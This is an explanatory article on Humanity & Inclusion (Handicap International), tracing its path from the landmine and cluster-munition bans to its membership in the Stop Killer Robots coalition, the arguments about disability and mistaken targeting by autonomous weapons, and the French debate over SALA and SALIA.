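# Humanity & Inclusion (Handicap International) and the campaign against autonomous weapons

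## The organisation, the earlier weapons bans and the Stop Killer Robots coalition

Humanity & Inclusion (HI) is a humanitarian organisation that works with disabled and vulnerable people in about sixty countries. Two French doctors and their wives founded it in 1982, under the name Handicap International, to help people maimed by landmines. Ten years later it helped to start the campaign that won an international treaty against anti-personnel mines. It is also one of about three hundred members of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a person choosing the target. Most of HI's known work on these weapons appeared under joint signatures.

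The Handicap International network adopted the name Humanity & Inclusion on 24 January 2018, but not all of its members use it. According to the organisation's website, the national associations in Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland still call themselves Handicap International, while those in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States use the new name. French and Belgian texts on autonomous weapons therefore usually use the old name. A Federation, created in 2009, runs the field programmes and uses either name depending on the country. The Belgian association, HI Belgium, dates from 1986 and has run its own campaigns.

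### From artificial limbs to lobbying

In 1982 some 160,000 Cambodians who had fled the Khmer Rouge were living in the Khao I Dang camps in Thailand, near the Cambodian border. More than 6,000 of them were amputees, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Our history*, and nobody was caring for them. The Hilton Foundation's *Humanity & Inclusion 2011* names the organisation's founders as the doctors Jean-Baptiste Richardier and Claude Simonnot and their wives, Marie and Marie-Eve. The first artificial limbs were made of bamboo and leather strips. Later ones used wood, iron bars and old tyres, and refugees learned to make and repair them. The first rehabilitation centres opened in camps in Thailand, Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos.

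In *Mine Action is Humanitarian Action*, a speech to mine-clearance specialists, Richardier recalled working as an obstetrician at Khao I Dang. The first mine victim he met there was a ten-year-old Khmer girl who had lost a leg. He said that people then called such injuries collateral damage, and that anger at this led the founders to set up the organisation.

By 1992 HI had helped more than 10,000 people in 26 countries who had lost limbs to mines. Its advocacy director, Anne Héry, says in HI's *For a mine-free world* (2022) that staff could see that care and prostheses were not enough. In 1992 HI began clearing mines in Cambodia, published its first report on mines and set up a department to lobby for their abolition.

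According to Richardier, the lobbying relied a good deal on personal contacts. Rae McGrath of the Mines Advisory Group, a British organisation, was writing a report on Cambodia called *The Cowards' War*, and Richardier offered to translate it so that every member of the French parliament could have a copy. Then the US senator Patrick Leahy wrote suggesting that France was the only permanent member of the Security Council likely to ask for a revision of the international rules on mines. HI went to Danielle Mitterrand, the president's wife, and she persuaded her husband to make the request. This account rests on Richardier's memory some twenty years later, though François Mitterrand is also credited in HI's own chronology with requesting the conference.

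At a meeting in New York in October 1992, HI founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines with five other organisations: Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. HI sat on the campaign's steering committee, which led more than 1,000 member groups by 1998, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998). The campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. HI sometimes describes itself as a co-winner, although strictly it was a founding member of the campaign that won.

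### How the two ban treaties came about

Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* traces the idea of "humanitarian disarmament" to this campaign. The term means banning or limiting weapons because of what they do to people, whereas older arms control focused mostly on the military balance between states. It also refers to a way of working in which NGOs collaborate closely with the governments of small and medium-sized countries.

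The campaign against landmines began with evidence from the field. Organisations that fitted artificial limbs and cleared mined land knew who was stepping on the mines, and they could contradict armies that called the weapon a defensive necessity. HI then built public pressure with pyramids of shoes in French cities and gathered signatures for a petition that reached a million names. By 1996, mine survivors were speaking at international meetings.

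The diplomacy began in an existing forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose Protocol II regulated mines without banning them. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The review conference that France had requested opened in Vienna, broke off, and resumed in Geneva, where it closed on 3 May 1996. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (2010) records general dismay that the conference, despite some welcome changes to the protocol, came nowhere near banning the mines.

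In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of 50 governments and 24 observers, including the landmine campaign, and ended it by inviting states to negotiate a ban in a separate process. States that wanted a ban could now write one without being held up by those that did not. HI analysed national legislation, contributed to draft laws and attended the conferences. In December 1997, fourteen months after the first conference, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after the fortieth ratification.

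The treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty also provides for the care and rehabilitation of victims, which was HI's original work. By 2022 it had 164 parties. It has since come under strain, and in April 2026 HI and the landmine campaign launched a joint effort to regain political support for it (Handicap International, 2026).

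The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. HI and its partners created the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, and HI collected evidence of what the weapons did to the people living where they fell. Norway led the negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, again outside the CCW. In October 2007 HI Belgium set up the Ban Advocates, a group of people from eleven countries, including Afghanistan, Laos, Lebanon and Serbia, whose lives cluster munitions had affected. They addressed delegates directly and took part until the process ended. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. It has unusually full provisions on helping victims. It is hard to say how much of that wording the Ban Advocates won, because many organisations and several governments were pushing for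 the same thing.

### Explosive weapons and the 2022 declaration

HI next campaigned against the use of bombs, shells and rockets in towns and cities. Nearly every army holds these weapons, and nobody expected states to give them up. In 2011 HI co-founded the International Network on Explosive Weapons, and in 2017 it launched its own campaign, "Stop Bombing Civilians". Diplomatic talks began in 2019, and states signed a political declaration in Dublin in November 2022.

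Humanity & Inclusion's *Written submission on the rights of persons with disabilities*, from February 2020, records HI's own contribution to the drafting. An early outline mentioned "the rights of persons with disabilities" in its passage on assistance to victims, and HI wanted to keep the phrase. To answer the possible objection that some states had never joined the UN's disability convention, HI pointed out that in June 2019 the Security Council, including the United States, had voted unanimously for a resolution that named the convention. It also cited the preamble of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which came from an earlier campaign. And it supported proposals that states break down their data on the harm from explosive weapons by sex, age and disability, which is needed to tell whether disabled civilians fare worse than others.

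A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while a political declaration only records what governments say they intend to do. A declaration can be quicker to agree, and states that would refuse a treaty may sign it. The coalition nevertheless considers a declaration inadequate for autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), a French report that lists HI among the members, argues that only a treaty would make states' duties clear. It adds that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, which can influence manufacturers, investors and even governments that never sign. HI has campaigned for a declaration on explosive weapons. This is compatible with the coalition's position, because explosive weapons were already in every arsenal and in 2018 the coalition still hoped to ban fully autonomous ones before anyone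 had built them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon by how it works when someone uses it. After a person activates the system, it can apply force for some period without further human approval, and the processing of sensor data determines what it hits, where and when. A drone, gun turret or missile may or may not fit the definition, depending on how its operators have set it.

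Samsung developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, for South Korea's border with the North. The coalition's 2018 report describes a machine gun joined to a camera and pattern-recognition software that can detect an intruder more than three kilometres away. A soldier has to authorise the shot, so in that setting the gun is not autonomous. Without the soldier's approval, the same hardware would be an autonomous weapon that targets people. Human Rights Watch quotes one of the developers as saying that the original version could fire automatically and that customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake.

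Like the weapons in this definition, a landmine goes off without anyone choosing the victim. But Human Rights Watch notes that specialists generally class mines as "automatic", because a mine has one simple trigger and a predictable response, and reserve "autonomous" for systems that act more freely in changing surroundings. The similarity is still close enough to explain why organisations from the campaign against landmines took an interest in autonomous weapons.

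### The coalition and HI's place in it

The coalition, originally named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), dates its founding to a meeting of seven NGOs in New York on 19 October 2012. It launched publicly in April 2013. The nine organisations on its steering committee at the launch did not include HI, but they did include Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, all veterans of the landmine campaign.

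The coalition had 85 member organisations in 48 countries in November 2018, and Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 301 in 76 countries. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and it now has its own secretariat in Geneva.

In 2018 the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. It now asks for a treaty prohibiting autonomous systems that target people, and any others that people cannot keep under meaningful human control. By the coalition's standard, control is meaningful if the people who use a weapon understand it and how it will behave in its surroundings, limit where, for how long and against what kind of target it operates, and can answer for the consequences. All other autonomous systems would remain legal, under rules meant to maintain that control. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would be illegal,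 but a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, such as the American Phalanx, could stay in service if its crew kept effective control of it.

No joining date for HI has been found, but it had very probably joined the coalition by November 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2014), for a CCW meeting that month, describes the delegates as coming from member NGOs and lists two HI staff: Marion Libertucci, head of its advocacy unit, and Alma Al Osta, its arms advocacy manager. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Delegation of Campaign Members* (2014), for the first CCW experts' meeting in May 2014, lists nobody from HI, but HI may already have been a member, as members had no duty to send anyone to Geneva. The French report of November 2018 explicitly names HI as a member, and in January 2024 its executive director, Manuel Patrouillard, signed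 an article in that capacity with representatives of the Observatoire des armements, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International France.

There is also no sign that HI has helped to govern the coalition. It was not on the 2013 committee, and it is not among the eleven organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), the nine in the 2025 annual report or the twelve on an undated list in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. These lists leave gaps of several years, so HI may have served briefly between them. On this evidence, though, its role differs from the one it had in the landmine campaign, which it co-founded and helped to run.

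### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, but it still works by consensus, the rule that frustrated the landmine campaign. Under the current mandate, a group of government experts must draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. The group was due to report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. More than 120 states support a binding treaty, by the coalition's count, and by November 2025 a group of 46 had declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but neither number is enough under the consensus rule. The coalition wrote in April 2025 that the CCW was unlikely ever to agree a mandate to negotiate, and called for a forum in which no state has a veto.

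The UN General Assembly is the obvious candidate, since it includes every member state and decides by vote. Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues (2024) reported, in the article that Patrouillard co-signed, that 152 countries, including France, voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023. That resolution commissioned a report from the Secretary-General, who has called for a treaty by 2026. A second resolution, in December 2024, set up informal consultations, which 96 states attended in New York in May 2025. A third passed in December 2025 with 164 votes. None of the three resolutions bans any weapons or opens treaty negotiations. The 2025 resolution refers the matter back to Geneva, calling on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

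## The arguments from mines, explosive weapons and disability

At the review conference of November 2026, states did not agree on the mandate campaigners wanted. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Loupia (2026), in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, the CCW's 128 parties agreed, under Russian pressure, only to prepare a text by 2028, and its rules may be optional. Supporters of a treaty therefore still have to persuade governments that one is worth having.

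HI has contributed to that effort mainly by signing the 2024 article by Fortin and colleagues and, through HI Belgium, Le Soir's *Carte blanche* (2021). There is no known statement on autonomous weapons by HI alone, under either of its names. The coalition's French members published the French report of 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2018), and HI was presumably one of them. The arguments in these texts closely match HI's experience, but outsiders cannot tell which sentences HI wrote.

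### The landmine as a simple autonomous weapon

The French report and the 2024 article cite mines chiefly as a precedent, since states banned them and could ban autonomous weapons too. Mines also work like autonomous weapons. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2022) quotes the ICRC's definition, under which the weapon strikes whatever fits a generalised "target profile" and its user does not know the specific target or the precise time or place. An anti-personnel mine meets most of this description. Its pressure plate is the sensor, and its target profile is anything that presses on the plate hard enough. The soldier who lays the mine knows where it will explode, but not when or whom it will kill.

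A mine's pressure plate measures only weight, so a child may set off a mine that a soldier laid to stop an enemy. A camera with recognition software collects far more information, which allows a much narrower target profile, but the software still compares whoever appears with a description fixed in advance. A mine can also explode long after the soldier's decision to lay it. As Canada reminded the Ottawa Treaty's members in 2025, mines injure children walking to school and farmers in their fields after armies have moved on. An autonomous weapon creates a similar delay, though usually a much shorter one. If a unit surrenders or a family comes home after someone has activated the weapon, nobody checks again before it fires.

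The comparison has limits. A mine can stay active for decades, whereas a drone's battery runs down and its operators may be able to call it back. The ICRC wants states to restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of use of any autonomous weapon they do not ban. Under tight limits, such a weapon could be less dangerous to civilians than a mine. But a mine stays where someone put it, so people can fence off a minefield, while a drone can search for targets. Its behaviour is also harder to predict. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in its 2018 report that a robot's reactions become unpredictable in situations its programmers did not foresee.

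The Ottawa Treaty bans mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the coalition supports and which would draw a similar line. On 3 December 2026, two weeks after the Geneva conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to revisit the idea of a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

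Such a ban has the advantage that it does not depend on how well software can tell a soldier from a civilian. Everybody matches the target profile of a gun that fires at human shapes, unlike that of a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. Vehicles are a harder case because they have people in them. A rule that allowed weapons to attack vehicles would also not protect someone whose wheelchair the software mistook for a vehicle.

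### Disability and mistaken targets

The wheelchair is one of three examples in a short box in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots report, along with a crutch that the weapon mistakes for a rifle and an unusual reaction that it mistakes for an attack. The box has no named author. HI is an obvious candidate because it is the disability specialist among the members, but nothing in the report confirms that HI wrote it.

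An autonomous weapon might mistake a crutch for a rifle if its training data contained many rifles and few crutches. A camera records a person holding something long and thin, and software compares the image with patterns from that data. If "armed person" gets the highest score and the score passes a set threshold, the weapon fires. The same picture on a screen might mislead a soldier too, but the soldier could wait, look again or notice the limp.

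Behaviour can also lead to errors. According to the French report, the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun can issue a warning and recognise passwords. A deaf person would not hear the warning, and someone with a speech impairment might give the password in a form the software rejected. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues list many similar difficulties in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. For example, a blind person cannot see a light signal, and a person with a psychosocial impairment may shout or fail to respond.

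Two of the study's four authors are Jesús Martínez, a Salvadoran mine survivor, and Anderson Henao Orozco, who is blind. The coalition helped fund the study. HI's link to it is indirect, through quotations from a 2021 paper on violence in Latin America that HI published with RED-LAT, a regional network of disabled people and mine survivors. The quoted passages describe how armed conflict intensifies violence against stigmatised groups, including disabled people.

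No field evidence yet shows that autonomous weapons harm disabled people more than others. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that bias in these weapons "has not been documented", because no one had used them on a large scale, and they argue from civilian software instead. In 2018 the researchers Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The French report presents 34.7% as the general rate, although it was the worst result. The test did not concern disability and the programs are now old, but the results show that software can work well for most people and badly for a particular group, which is the assumption behind the disability argument.

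The study also describes cases in which people made the fatal mistake. Soldiers in Cameroon shot dead a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. According to a report the study cites, 23 disabled people died during Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, partly because telephone and leaflet warnings did not reach disabled people as well as others. These cases show that failing to respond as armed men expect can be dangerous, and that human judgement is an unreliable safeguard. Against this, the study argues that courts can hold a person responsible, and that machines would repeat human prejudices on a larger scale.

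They also doubt that more pictures of disabled people in the training data would solve the problem, because disability takes too many forms to fit fixed categories. They are probably right about behaviour, but better data ought to help a good deal with recognising crutches and wheelchairs, and a government could require tests with them before approving a weapon.

Newer work has not supplied the missing evidence. In *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Howard and Bernasky (2026) call the disproportionate harm predictable but give no documented case. Their paper, written for the Disability Rights and Disarmament Initiative at Cape Breton University in Canada, is mostly about procedure. They want disability to be a separate agenda item in any treaty negotiations, and disabled people and their organisations to judge whether military AI respects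 their rights. They also point out that a General Assembly resolution of December 2025 on military AI mentions bias related to gender, race and age, but not disability. HI worked on this kind of wording for the declaration on explosive weapons, but there is no known comparable submission from it on autonomous weapons.

### Explosive weapons, and software that proposes targets

A large bomb that explodes in a street injures people other than its target, however carefully someone chose the target. In a town, an autonomous weapon with a heavy warhead would therefore do the kind of harm HI already campaigns against, even if its software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

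Fortin and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomous weapons would make war deadlier for civilians. Armies could deploy them cheaply, in large numbers and without soldiers, and armed groups that ignore the laws of war might get hold of them. The French report adds that governments may start wars more readily if they risk fewer of their own troops. These predictions are plausible but unproven.

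Evidence from current wars is hard to interpret. Promoters of new military technology often promise greater precision, and the ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair reply, but it shows little about autonomy in particular, since the destruction also depends on how many targets commanders attack and how much civilian harm they accept. In its annual report, Stop Killer Robots blames significant harm to civilians in present conflicts on the lack of rules for autonomous weapons and, "more broadly", for AI in the use of force.

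This broader category includes decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets for a person to approve or reject. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI lists them separately from autonomous weapons. If someone approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous under the coalition's definition, even if the approval takes only a few seconds. The coalition has written more cautiously about autonomous weapons themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025) refers to the "reported use" of systems "with concerning levels of autonomy".

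States discuss military AI in a separate UN process. Howard and Bernasky report that the resolution of December 2025 passed by 167 votes to 5, with Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents, and led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Before the talks, the coalition called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Civilian deaths after a person has approved the software's proposals directly support the case for that moratorium. They support a treaty on autonomous weapons less directly, by suggesting that armies may rely too much on a machine's classifications.

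### Whether the mine and cluster-munition bans worked

Campaigners also argue that bans work, even on states that never join them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots report claims that the Ottawa Treaty cut the number of mine victims to a tenth in the 15 years between the 1990s and 2013. This is an exaggeration. Landmine Monitor, the landmine campaign's yearly survey, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013, a fall of nearly two-thirds. A tenfold fall is conceivable only when measured from the much higher estimates of the 1990s, before systematic counting began.

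Casualties were also unusually low in 2013. According to the French report itself, the harm had since increased, and Landmine Monitor recorded more than 6,000 casualties in 2024, or about 17 a day. In 2025 Canada said it was "deeply alarmed" by the rising number of victims of mines and improvised explosive devices. The treaty very probably saved many lives, because it obliged its members to destroy their stocks and clear their land. It is harder to say how much of the fall in casualties it caused, since some wars also ended in those years.

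The French report argues that a ban also affects countries that have not joined it. It notes that the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, although the United States was not part of the convention, and that the stigma can make export licences harder to get. But the American army kept its stocks, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. Fortin and colleagues mention the "flurry of concern" over Russian and Ukrainian use of cluster munitions, though neither army stopped using them.

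In November 2024 the Biden administration also approved Ukraine's use of landmines, even though Ukraine is a party to the Ottawa Treaty. *Biden Administration's Approval of Landmine Use by Ukraine Undermines International Norms* (2024), a protest published in Canada, warned that failure to act would embolden other states to disregard the treaty.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, which still has 161 members. In February 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland wanted to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat. Finnish and Polish companies have signalled that they are ready to make mines, whereas campaigners had hoped the treaty would deter manufacturers. Ukraine has suspended its obligations, although the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during a war. Canada maintains that the obligations bind members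 "at all times".

A writer in 19FortyFive, who worked with the Canadian foreign ministry when it hosted the signing of the Ottawa Treaty, argues that the bans on mines and cluster munitions "no longer make strategic sense". That is too sweeping, given how many states remain in the treaty. But all five countries that left it border Russia, which never joined. A ban seems weakest where its members fear invasion by a country outside it.

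A ban on autonomous weapons could be harder to sustain than the ban on mines. Armies may expect more from these weapons than they did from mines. Violations would also be harder to prove, because inspectors can count the mines in a depot but cannot see a gun's settings from the outside.

Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent. A protocol to the CCW banned them before any army had used them in battle, and the ICRC cites the ban as evidence that early action works. However, no army had come to depend on those lasers, and armies may soon depend on autonomous weapons.

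### Existing law and more accurate machines

Some opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough, because a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal. The French report replied that the laws of war regulate the use of weapons but not their development or production. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but according to the report few do, and their procedures vary. Mines Action Canada wants better reviews as well as new law.

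Governments also disagree about what existing law permits. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, argues that this disagreement is a reason to write clearer rules. The argument is strong, but a government that reads the law permissively can still refuse to join a treaty based on a strict reading. The objection that states must first agree on a definition is weaker. GRIP (2020), a Belgian peace research institute, points out that negotiators of several earlier arms treaties left the definitions until the end.

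Accuracy is a more serious problem for campaigners. A machine does not panic, tire or take revenge, so it might kill fewer civilians by mistake than a frightened soldier. In 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered that lawful targeting requires the analytical ability of a human brain, and that no machine would match this in the foreseeable future. Its evidence included a face-recognition program that had wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminal suspects.

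AI has improved greatly since then, and that answer is now dated. Campaigners have also become more careful. In 2024 Fortin and colleagues wrote that it was "by no means clear" that AI could respect international law. In its *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Human Rights Watch expressed "serious doubts" that these weapons could distinguish lawful from unlawful targets.

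If machines became more accurate than soldiers, much of the argument about mistaken targets would be weaker, including the disability argument, although unusual cases would remain. The dangers of mass use and proliferation would persist and might grow, since more accurate weapons would be more attractive to buyers. Stop Killer Robots also warns that very fast systems could make a conflict escalate out of control.

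The same page raises the question of whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would be responsible for an unlawful killing. Better accuracy would make such killings rarer but would not settle who is responsible. Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *Terminator Ethics*, observes that no weapon is entirely free of human intervention, which suggests that the law could hold the person who activates it responsible. States could agree on such a rule without banning every autonomous weapon. Cottier, in a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, also seeks a middle way between a complete ban and no rules. He proposes that states recognise that fully autonomous lethal weapons without meaningful human control can never comply with the laws of war.

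The moral argument holds that letting a machine choose whom to kill would be wrong even if it accurately picked a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) bases this argument on the Martens clause, a rule that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war where no specific law does. Fortin and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot understand the value of a human life, so nobody should let it make that choice.

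If autonomous weapons did spare civilians, a ban would mean that some people died who might have lived. Supporters of a ban can answer that an army could use the same software to warn a soldier against a mistaken shot and leave the decision to the soldier. This would not work when there is no time for a person to decide, as when missiles are approaching a ship, but the coalition's proposal would still allow automatic missile defences.

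## Campaigning in France

France was an obvious government for HI and its partners to lobby. It has a permanent seat on the Security Council and a large arms industry, and its diplomats had helped to start the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. It had also reversed its position on cluster munitions. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' French report of 2018, France at first called these weapons militarily indispensable, considered existing law sufficient and did not support the Oslo Process. It later joined the process, signed the convention in 2008 and had destroyed its stocks by 2016, more than two years early. The campaigners gave some of the credit to deputies, financial institutions and civil society, and evidently hoped France would change its position on autonomous weapons too.

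### The report of November 2018

The coalition's French members published the report on 7 November 2018, a few days before the first Paris Peace Forum and two weeks before the CCW's annual meeting. They asked France to commit to negotiating, without delay, a binding treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. They also asked it to specify what human control it considered necessary when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target, and to adopt national policies and laws to prevent the development, production and use of these weapons.

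Much of the report concerns a mismatch between what French leaders said in public and what French diplomats proposed in Geneva. In a spring 2018 interview with *Wired*, President Emmanuel Macron said he was "categorically" opposed to letting machines decide to kill, because nobody would then be responsible. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, promised that France would not let "killer robots" emerge. But since 2016 French diplomats had suggested in the CCW that existing law might be enough and that a ban would be premature. In August 2018 they proposed only a political declaration.

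These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can refuse to build a weapon and still doubt that a treaty would stop others from building it. The campaigners had a stronger case when they said that the proposal fell short of the rhetoric. A president who rules out a weapon completely gives up little by signing a treaty against it, and has reason to sign because his successors may think differently.

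The campaigners suspected that the ministry and the arms industry wanted to keep the option open, though they offered this only as a possible explanation. They listed French programmes with growing autonomy, including Neuron, an unmanned combat aircraft led by Dassault and meant to detect and recognise ground targets by itself, and Optio, a ground robot with a 20 mm cannon, which could lock on to a target but needed a person's order to fire. These programmes show that autonomy was spreading through French weapons, but not that France meant to let weapons fire without a person's order.

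HI's role in the French campaign is unclear. The report mentions it only as a member of the coalition. The back cover lists the websites of the coalition, Human Rights Watch, Sciences Citoyennes (a French group concerned with science and democracy) and the Observatoire des armements, which monitors the arms trade. In its launch statement, Human Rights Watch (2018) named Anne-Sophie Simpere as the author and quoted people from the same three organisations, but nobody from HI.

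### A deputy's question and the ministry's answer

The report soon reached parliament. On 4 December 2018 the official journal published written question no. 14846 to the foreign minister, by Lagleize, a deputy from the MoDem, a centrist party allied with Macron. In *Interdiction des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (robots tueurs)*, he urged France to meet the campaigners' three demands, which he repeated almost word for word. He also used their main arguments and their figures of 20 Nobel peace laureates and 160 religious leaders. He wrote of the "eve" of the CCW meeting, which had ended on 23 November, so he had probably drafted the question before then.

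The deputy did not name the coalition, but he must have worked from its report or from something based on it. This is a modest success for a campaign document, because a minister might ignore a report but has to answer a deputy in writing. We don't know who brought the report to him, so HI can claim no more credit than any other French member of the coalition.

The ministry replied on 29 January 2019 that opening negotiations immediately would not be the right response, because states had no agreed definition of the weapons and the main powers able to build them would very probably not ratify a ban. It questioned the value of a preventive norm accepted only by the states least likely to be concerned. France preferred to go step by step within the CCW, where it and Germany had proposed a declaration. The ministry cited as a first result the principles that the experts' group had drawn up in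 August 2018, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

The first reason is weak because the declaration France preferred would also need a definition, as the campaigners had already pointed out. The second is stronger, but a treaty that France joined would bind at least one country able to build autonomous weapons. The ministry did not respond to the demand for national legislation.

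### SALA and SALIA

On 29 April 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, published an opinion that partly answered the demand that France specify the necessary human control. There is no evidence that the campaign prompted the opinion, which became the basis of French doctrine. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report for the National Assembly, Pribetich (2026) explains how the opinion divides weapons into two classes.

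France rejects a SALA, or lethal autonomous weapons system, if it can change the limits of its own mission or act without human validation. It accepts a SALIA, a lethal weapons system that "integrates autonomy", if the system operates within a strictly defined framework, in situations its users have planned for, and a person still makes the final decision to engage. Supporters of the distinction count missile defences and targeting aids among the SALIA. Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, gave the example of a guided missile that steers itself towards a target someone has chosen.

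This resembles the coalition's proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but the French category of forbidden weapons can be very narrow. Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), on a French government information site, quotes the parliamentary text, which describes an autonomous system as one that can determine how it acts and may even assign itself a mission or depart from the original intention. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so if this is the test, France gives up very little by rejecting SALA. A drone that hunts for tanks in an area its operator has marked out might pass as a SALIA, but it would be an autonomous weapon under the coalition's definition because nobody picks the individual tank.

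Much therefore depends on when humans exercise control. Constance Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, told the Assembly's European affairs committee in June 2026 that France supported "appropriate" control, whose amount and timing vary with the weapon and the mission. This control includes what people do before the mission, such as checking data, testing the system and limiting where and for how long it may operate. Under this approach, more control before the mission permits more autonomy during it. Pribetich instead wanted "effective" control, meaning that a person understands the system, can detect its errors, and has the time and the power to stop it. This is much closer to the coalition's idea of meaningful human control.

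He also objected that the line between SALA and SALIA is too formal and that states could evade it. Once the law set a threshold, a state could build weapons just below it that could quickly be made more autonomous in a war. Pribetich compared this, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon. The South Korean sentry gun, for example, would only need the soldier's approval removed.

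Another danger is that human control weakens without anyone changing a setting. If software prepares every decision and the operator has only seconds to respond, approval may become a formality, yet the weapon would still be classified as a SALIA.

Pribetich proposes judging a system by the real quality of human control, including what the operator knows, whether there is time to intervene and how predictable the weapon is. These are better tests than whether a machine is "fully" autonomous. But the problem he identified remains, because an army under pressure can also shorten the time for intervention or stop training its operators properly. His objection counts against any treaty based on human control unless states find a way to check how armies use their weapons.

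### The 2024 article and the choice of forum

HI's clearest intervention in France was a January 2024 article co-signed by its executive director, Manuel Patrouillard. In it, Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues praised France for starting the multilateral talks, then asked it to support negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, which they called the only realistic way to get strong rules soon. They wrote that a few countries, "notably Russia and India", had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block talks that most states wanted.

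In 2018 the campaigners had pressed France to change its position within the CCW, but they had since given up on that forum. They also asked France to consider matters that the Geneva talks had neglected, including human rights, proliferation and the risk that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a war.

No direct reply from the government is known, but its 2019 answer already contained the main objection, that if the big military powers stay out, the treaty restrains only those who join. France might accept limits that Russia could ignore. The major powers do take part in the CCW, and in the committee debate of June 2026, Le Grip called it the only competent and relevant forum for a binding instrument. Jordan Guitton of the far-right National Rally also wanted talks that included all the great military powers, led by French diplomats rather than the European Union.

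The difficulty with this position is that powers unwilling to ratify a strict treaty can also veto one in Geneva, and they may offer nothing in return for being included. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, called the French attitude hypocritical for this reason. He said everyone knew that Russia would block progress in the CCW, so France could support a treaty there and blame someone else when it failed.

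Saintoul also identified the question underlying the procedural dispute, whether states that kept autonomous weapons would win wars against states that gave them up. He wanted the willing states to examine this openly and show that they would not endanger themselves. The campaigners' article does not address this question. Its signatories relied on the precedents of mines and cluster munitions and on the stigma that a ban creates, which will do little to reassure a general who expects to face swarms of autonomous drones.

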